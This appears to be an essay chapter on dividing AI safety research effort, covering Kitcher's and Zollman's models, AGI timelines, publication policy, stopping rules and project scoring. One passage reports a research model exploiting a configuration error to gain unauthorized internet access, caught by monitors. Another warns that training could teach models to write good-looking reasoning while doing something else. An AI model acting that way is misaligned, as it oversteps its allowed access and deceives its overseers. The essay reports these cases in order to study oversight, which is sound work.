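Philip Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) explains why a scientific community should not have everyone pursue the method most likely to succeed. Kitcher imagines chemists in 1787 choosing between an older theory with 51% of the support and a newer one with 49%. An experiment at noon swaps the figures. If all the chemists follow the evidence, they all work on the old theory in the morning and the new one in the afternoon. Each chemist is acting reasonably, but the community needs people working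 on both theories when their support is so close.

A few researchers have sometimes helped their field by persisting with an idea even when the evidence seemed strongly against it. In the 1920s and 1930s, the forces needed to move continents seemed impossibly large on geophysical grounds. Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept working on continental drift anyway, and geologists later accepted that the continents move.

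Suppose ten researchers can use either of two routes, at most one of which will work. With n researchers, the chances of success are

first route: 0.6 × (1 − 0.7^n)

second route: 0.3 × (1 − 0.7^n).

The first route's chance of success can never exceed 60%, and each extra researcher closes 30% of the remaining gap to that limit. Because only one route can work, the chance that somebody succeeds is the sum of the two routes' chances. In the last column of the table, a success on the second route is worth 1.5 times as much as one on the first, assuming it leads to safer AI.

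| On the first route | On the second route | Chance that somebody succeeds | Value if the second route is safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 58.3% | 0.583 |
| 8 | 2 | 71.8% | 0.795 |
| 7 | 3 | 74.8% | 0.846 |
| 6 | 4 | 75.7% | 0.871 |
| 5 | 5 | 74.9% | 0.874 |
| 4 | 6 | 72.1% | 0.853 |

If the routes are equally safe, the best split is six researchers on the first route and four on the second, even though the first is twice as promising. The tenth researcher on the first route would add only 0.7 percentage points to its chance of success, while the first researcher on the second route would add 9. If success by the second route is worth 1.5 times as much, the best split is five and five, by a small margin. That split stays best until success by the second route is worth almost three times as much, so a rough estimate of how much safer a route is will often be enough to choose a split.

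For curves of this shape, Kitcher's solution amounts to starting with an even split and then moving

ln(p₁ ÷ p₂) ÷ 2k

researchers to the first route. Here p₁ and p₂ are the highest chances the two routes could reach, and k measures how quickly they respond to extra people. In the example k is about 0.36, so a route that is twice as promising deserves only one person more than half.

To simplify the algebra, Kitcher assumed that only one route could work. If the two routes succeeded or failed independently, the best split would be seven and three, with a 64% chance of at least one success. Dividing the researchers would then raise the chance of success by less than six percentage points over putting everyone on the first route, compared with 17 in the original example.

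The example also assumes that the first person on a route contributes the most. Kitcher considers routes on which a few people achieve very little until enough others join them. If a route needs the whole workforce to reach its full chance of success, everyone should work on the one more likely to succeed. This is a good reason for the ten researchers not to divide themselves among their three proposals, since three people doing neuroscience for two years might produce nothing usable. The field has to divide the work among teams that are each large enough to finish something.

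### Whether researchers would divide themselves

Nobody decides for the whole AI field who works on what. *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, a 2017 account of an interview with the future head of Anthropic, reports his view that there were many more promising directions than researchers, and that what the field explored therefore depended heavily on researchers' interests.

Kitcher argues that ambition can improve on this. Suppose one researcher on the successful route wins a prize, and everyone on that route is equally likely to win it. With eight researchers on the first route and two on the second, someone on the first has a 7.1% chance of the prize. Moving to the second would lower this to 6.6%, because three people would then be competing there. Someone on the second route has a 7.7% chance, which would fall to 6.4% if they moved to the first. Nobody gains by switching, and the community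 has a 72% chance of success, compared with 58% if everyone chose the more promising route.

But people who want a prize have no reason to care that the second route is safer. To keep five researchers on each route, a funder would have to make the second route's prize about 1.8 times as large. Large communities have another problem if a route needs a critical mass of researchers, because one person who switches to it achieves too little to make the switch worthwhile. Kitcher suggests that the head of a laboratory can help by moving a whole group at once.

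The model works less well for AI than for chemistry because a successful AI project can do harm, whereas the chemists all want an answer and don't mind which method produces it. If reaching human-level AI by the first route would be worse than not having it yet, nobody should work on that route except to make it safer.

### Zollman's model of communication

A field that starts out divided between approaches may still converge on one too early, because teams read one another's first results. *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (Zollman, 2007) simulated researchers choosing between an established method and a new one.

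The researchers know that the established method works 50% of the time. The new one works 50.1% of the time, but they know only that its success rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. In each round, each researcher uses whichever method they think is better, counts how often it works and shares the result with their neighbours. Everyone then updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Using the established method produces no information about the new one, so if all the researchers abandon the new method, they will never learn that it is better.

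If everyone sees every result, one unlucky batch of results can lead the whole community to abandon a new method. If the researchers form a ring and each hears from only two others, the bad results reach fewer people, and somebody is more likely to keep trying the method until better results come in. Zollman found that communities with fewer connections took longer to agree but were more likely to agree on the better method.

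*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations over a wider range of settings, with 4 to 100 researchers and a success rate for the new method of 50.1% to 70%. Each combination was run at least 10,000 times. Less communication helped only when the problem was especially hard, with few researchers, small batches of data and a tiny difference between the methods, and otherwise it only slowed the researchers down.

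The original problem was hard because the success rates of Zollman's two methods differed by only 0.1 percentage points. When a method works about half the time, the typical random error in its measured success rate is 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of trials. Researchers therefore need 250,000 trials to get the error down to 0.1 percentage points. If the methods differed by five percentage points, 100 trials would get the error down to the size of the difference.

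Keeping information from people is only one way to preserve variety. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many mechanisms known to help groups solve problems do so by keeping different solutions under consideration for longer. One of these is inertia, meaning that people are slow to change what they are doing. *Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry* examines whether temporary diversity is really a decisive factor in how efficiently scientists find the best theory.

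Some questions in AI are easy by this standard. If a memory method raises an agent's success rate from 50% to 55%, a team will find out quickly. It is much harder to tell whether a training method makes a model slightly less likely to deceive people in rare situations, so a few unlucky experiments could put everybody off a good idea. Even so, a safety team would do better to publish its results and keep working on its unpopular approach for a period agreed in advance. Hiding the results to preserve diversity would also hide failures that other people need to know about.

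### How much time is left

Research that takes ten years is of little use if human-level AI arrives in three. Some forecasts made in 2026 are very short, such as the 2027 date Lifland, Halstead and colleagues gave for AI able to replace a company's AI researchers. In the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei expected "a country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years. But people who agree with Genewein and colleagues that AI still lacks important parts could reasonably expect a longer wait. These forecasts also concern different milestones, since a company might automate its AI research some time before AI could do everything else people can.

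A researcher who is unsure when human-level AI will arrive should therefore spread the probability over many years. The next table compares two projects under three invented forecasts. The first project takes two years and is worth 1 unit if human-level AI arrives in three years, 0.5 if it arrives in eight, and 0.2 if it arrives in 25, because new methods will gradually make the result obsolete. The second takes ten years and is worth 3 units if it finishes before human-level AI arrives.

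| Forecast | AI in 3 years | AI in 8 years | AI in 25 years | Value of two-year project | Value of ten-year project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| Spread out | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Long | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.37 | 1.80 |

The ten-year project is worth more under the spread-out forecast, even though it has a 70% chance of finishing too late. The two-year project would be the better choice if the ten-year project were worth less than about 2 units when it succeeded. The field should have both kinds of project, for much the same reason that it should have people on more than one route.

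The table slightly undervalues long projects, because many of them produce something useful along the way and AI may help researchers do ten years of work in less time. AI will probably speed up mathematical theory more than neuroscience, where researchers often have to wait for animals to grow up and learn.

Amodei said in the 2017 conversation that safety work becomes more important the sooner AGI might arrive, because with more time people would be more likely to make balanced progress on what AI can do and what it aims for. If the short forecasts are right, that is a reason to do more safety work and to choose projects that can finish soon.

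### Publish, share selectively or withhold

Once the team has a result, it can publish the result in full, share it only with certain groups or keep it secret. Publication lets other researchers check the result, use it and avoid repeating the team's mistakes, but it also makes the result available to people who will use it carelessly.

Clune faced this choice with AI-generating algorithms in 2019, and published even though he thought the route was dangerous. He thought society would likely take the fastest route whatever anyone said. If so, keeping quiet would have gained little time, and publishing at least gave safety researchers a chance to prepare.

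This is a good reason to publish a general idea that others would soon have had, especially when the paper explains the dangers, but a weaker reason to publish working code that would save a careless developer six months. A warning can also attract people to the approach it describes. Anyone who read that this was probably the fastest route to general AI learned what to work on if they wanted to get there first, and Clune later helped found a company that is trying to do so.

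*Which paths to powerful AI should be boosted?* suggests a more selective policy, in which developers prioritize publishing research that helps others on the safer routes. If the dangerous route is ahead, quick progress on a safer one might move it into the lead, and then even researchers who don't care about safety would switch to it. The post also suggests, as a guess, that networks that pass information in one direction may be safer than ones that loop, and that systems trained on the process may be safer than ones trained only on the outcome.

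Each of those guesses is uncertain, and the policy can go wrong if they are wrong. For example, a team that published only its work on process-based training might help models learn to write reasoning that looks good while they do something else. A result can also help more than one route, as brain scanning does.

Amodei hopes that published safety methods will spread among companies in what he calls a "Race to the Top", and he says competition for staff helps. When people choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times. Amodei has an interest in describing his company as a good influence, but the mechanism is plausible for practices that cost little. A company that loses job candidates over safety has a reason to respond even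 if its customers don't care.

Sharing a result selectively works best with very few recipients. If each recipient group has a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with five groups and 64% with fifty. Just knowing that a method works can also help competitors, as happened when DeepSeek followed OpenAI in developing run-time reasoning. A team that wants to withhold a method should therefore be cautious about announcing an impressive score.

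The readability team should probably publish nearly everything, because its method protects people only if developers use it. The memory team could publish its ways of finding and undoing bad lessons, along with the failures it saw, and withhold the method that makes an agent learn quickly. Outsiders would then have trouble checking its claims, so it should let an independent group test the agent under supervision. The neuroscience team's findings about social motives would be worth publishing, but the team might also discover something about how the cortex learns, which could speed up brain-inspired AI.

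Deciding what to publish is easier before there are any results, because a researcher who has just found a striking new ability in an AI system wants to tell people about it, and universities and companies both reward those who do.

### Stopping rules fixed in advance

The same temptation affects decisions to stop. After eighteen months on a project, almost any team can find a reason to continue for three more months. A stopping rule helps if the team writes it down at the start and specifies what to measure, which result would end the project, and who will decide whether that result has occurred. Ideally, that person would not lose a job or a paper by ending the project.

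The memory team might agree to stop making its agent more capable if the agent ever kept acting on a lesson that researchers had deleted. Suppose the team runs 300 independent trials and this never happens. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean trials would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The team can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1% in situations like those it tested. It knows much less about unfamiliar situations, and an agent that works for a million customers will meet many of them.

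As a simple example, Anthropic makes its researchers wait 14 days after a new frontier model finishes training before they use it for capability research.

This rule is easy to follow, but it only delays the research. The researchers can start on the fifteenth day even if nobody has learned anything reassuring. Somebody also has to decide which models advance the frontier, and a company in a hurry might describe a new model as a minor update. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei has proposed for legislation would be stricter, partly because a government agency could extend it substantially if it saw a reason to.

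OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* covers three stages: research, use by the company's own staff, and release to outside users. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before they move to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Before staff can use a model outside the research environment, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can catch unsafe behavior.

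A review like this is more useful than a fixed wait because it can end with a refusal. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet its safety standards. The company also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access. EconoTimes reports that a system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt, and that output from the most capable research models also stops if Control Room fails.

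However, how strict a review is depends on its standard, and a company that makes money by releasing models has a reason to choose a lenient one. Tests by outsiders help, and OpenAI says it uses them for its most capable models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those engineers write for aircraft and nuclear power stations. OpenAI describes safety cases as something to aim for, because each new level of capability makes AI behave in ways that are hard to predict.

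Amodei also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. That is a serious promise, but it is hard to hold a company to, because Anthropic would have to say what evidence would change its mind before anyone could tell whether the condition had been met or quietly dropped.

### Stopping now

Some people think the condition for stopping has already been met. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, where slowing down a little is not enough and the driver has to stop. He argues that waiting 14 days for each new generation of models would add only 84 days, even if Anthropic could train six more generations before losing control and nothing else advanced while it waited. He thinks a company on course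 to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whether or not its rivals do the same.

Lifland would also like AI companies to pause their research as soon as possible, mainly to gain time and show China that America is serious about negotiating a slowdown. If the negotiations failed and China was determined to race to superintelligence, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland doubts that a year or two is enough to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, even with AI doing much of the safety research.

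Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because people would lose its benefits. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that investing in safety is no longer enough, and that companies must also slow the advance of capabilities enough for work on preventing risks to keep up.

The disagreement is partly about what rivals would do. If one leading company stopped while the others were a few months behind, the direct delay might be short. Most of the benefit would then have to come from influencing governments, the public and the other companies, and nobody can estimate that influence well. It could be large, since a company that gave up billions of dollars would be hard to dismiss as a publicity seeker. Häggström's argument doesn't depend on this influence, because he thinks even a short delay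 is worth having if catastrophe is otherwise likely.

The ten researchers have an easier decision than Anthropic because they have no customers to lose to a less careful company, and it wouldn't matter if someone got ahead of them. If they agree with Häggström, they can drop the memory method and still work on readability, as long as they test it on existing models and don't publish anything that mainly makes models more capable.

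### Scoring the three projects

The table below scores the three proposals under the spread-out forecast. The formula is

safety gain × chance of working × time factor − cost.

The safety gain is what the project would add beyond what others would soon have found anyway. The time factor is the share of that gain that would still matter when human-level AI arrives. It is 61% for the memory and readability projects, which resemble the two-year project in the forecast table. It is 30% for neuroscience, which would probably take at least ten years to affect how anyone builds AI. The cost is the safety knowledge lost by making human-level AI arrive sooner, measured in the same units as the earlier net-gain model.

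| | Memory method | Readable reasoning | Social motives | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leads toward human-level AI? | Probably | Slightly | Only if AI becomes more like a brain | Judgement; the team can test it for memory |
| Safety gain | 3 | 5 | 9 | Judgement |
| Chance of working | 70% | 60% | 30% | Judgement |
| Time factor | 61% | 61% | 30% | Calculated from an invented forecast |
| Cost | 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Judgement |
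| **Score** | **−0.7** | **1.5** | **0.7** | Calculated |

The memory method gets some credit because the team would learn about limiting and undoing what an agent has learned, but it has the largest downside because companies would use it immediately. Readable reasoning has a fairly high estimated chance of working because other researchers have already restored some of what training had damaged. Social motives have the largest potential benefit, since an AI that cared about people would be safer even when nobody was watching. The score of 9 may be too high, because a two-year grant would pay for only the beginning of that research.

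The estimate of how much time is left is the one most likely to change which option ranks first. Under the long forecast, neuroscience overtakes readability, with a score of 1.5 against 0.8. Under the short forecast, readability scores 2.4 and neuroscience scores almost nothing. The memory method scores below zero under both.

Readability would also rank below neuroscience if its chance of working were below about a third. That could easily happen if the next generation of models can do most of its dangerous planning without writing anything down. The team should look for signs of this before it starts, for example by measuring how much worse the newest models do on long tasks when they have to answer without written steps. If they do almost as well, a better record of those steps will not protect anyone for long.

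The memory method would need more than one change to rank first. If another group were about to publish a similar method, the cost would fall from 2 to 0.2 and the score would rise to 1.1, ahead of neuroscience but still behind readability. To overtake readability, the safety gain would also have to rise from 3 to a little over 4. This might happen if lessons stored as text worked as well as changes to the network's parameters, and the team could get other developers to store lessons as text before a less readable format became locked in.

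The formula does not include any benefit from reaching human-level AI sooner, although these researchers want to advance general intelligence. If having it a year earlier were worth more than about 13 units, for example because of the diseases it would cure, the memory method would rank first. This threshold is higher than the one in the net-gain model, where speeding up AI becomes worthwhile in itself at 10 units a year.
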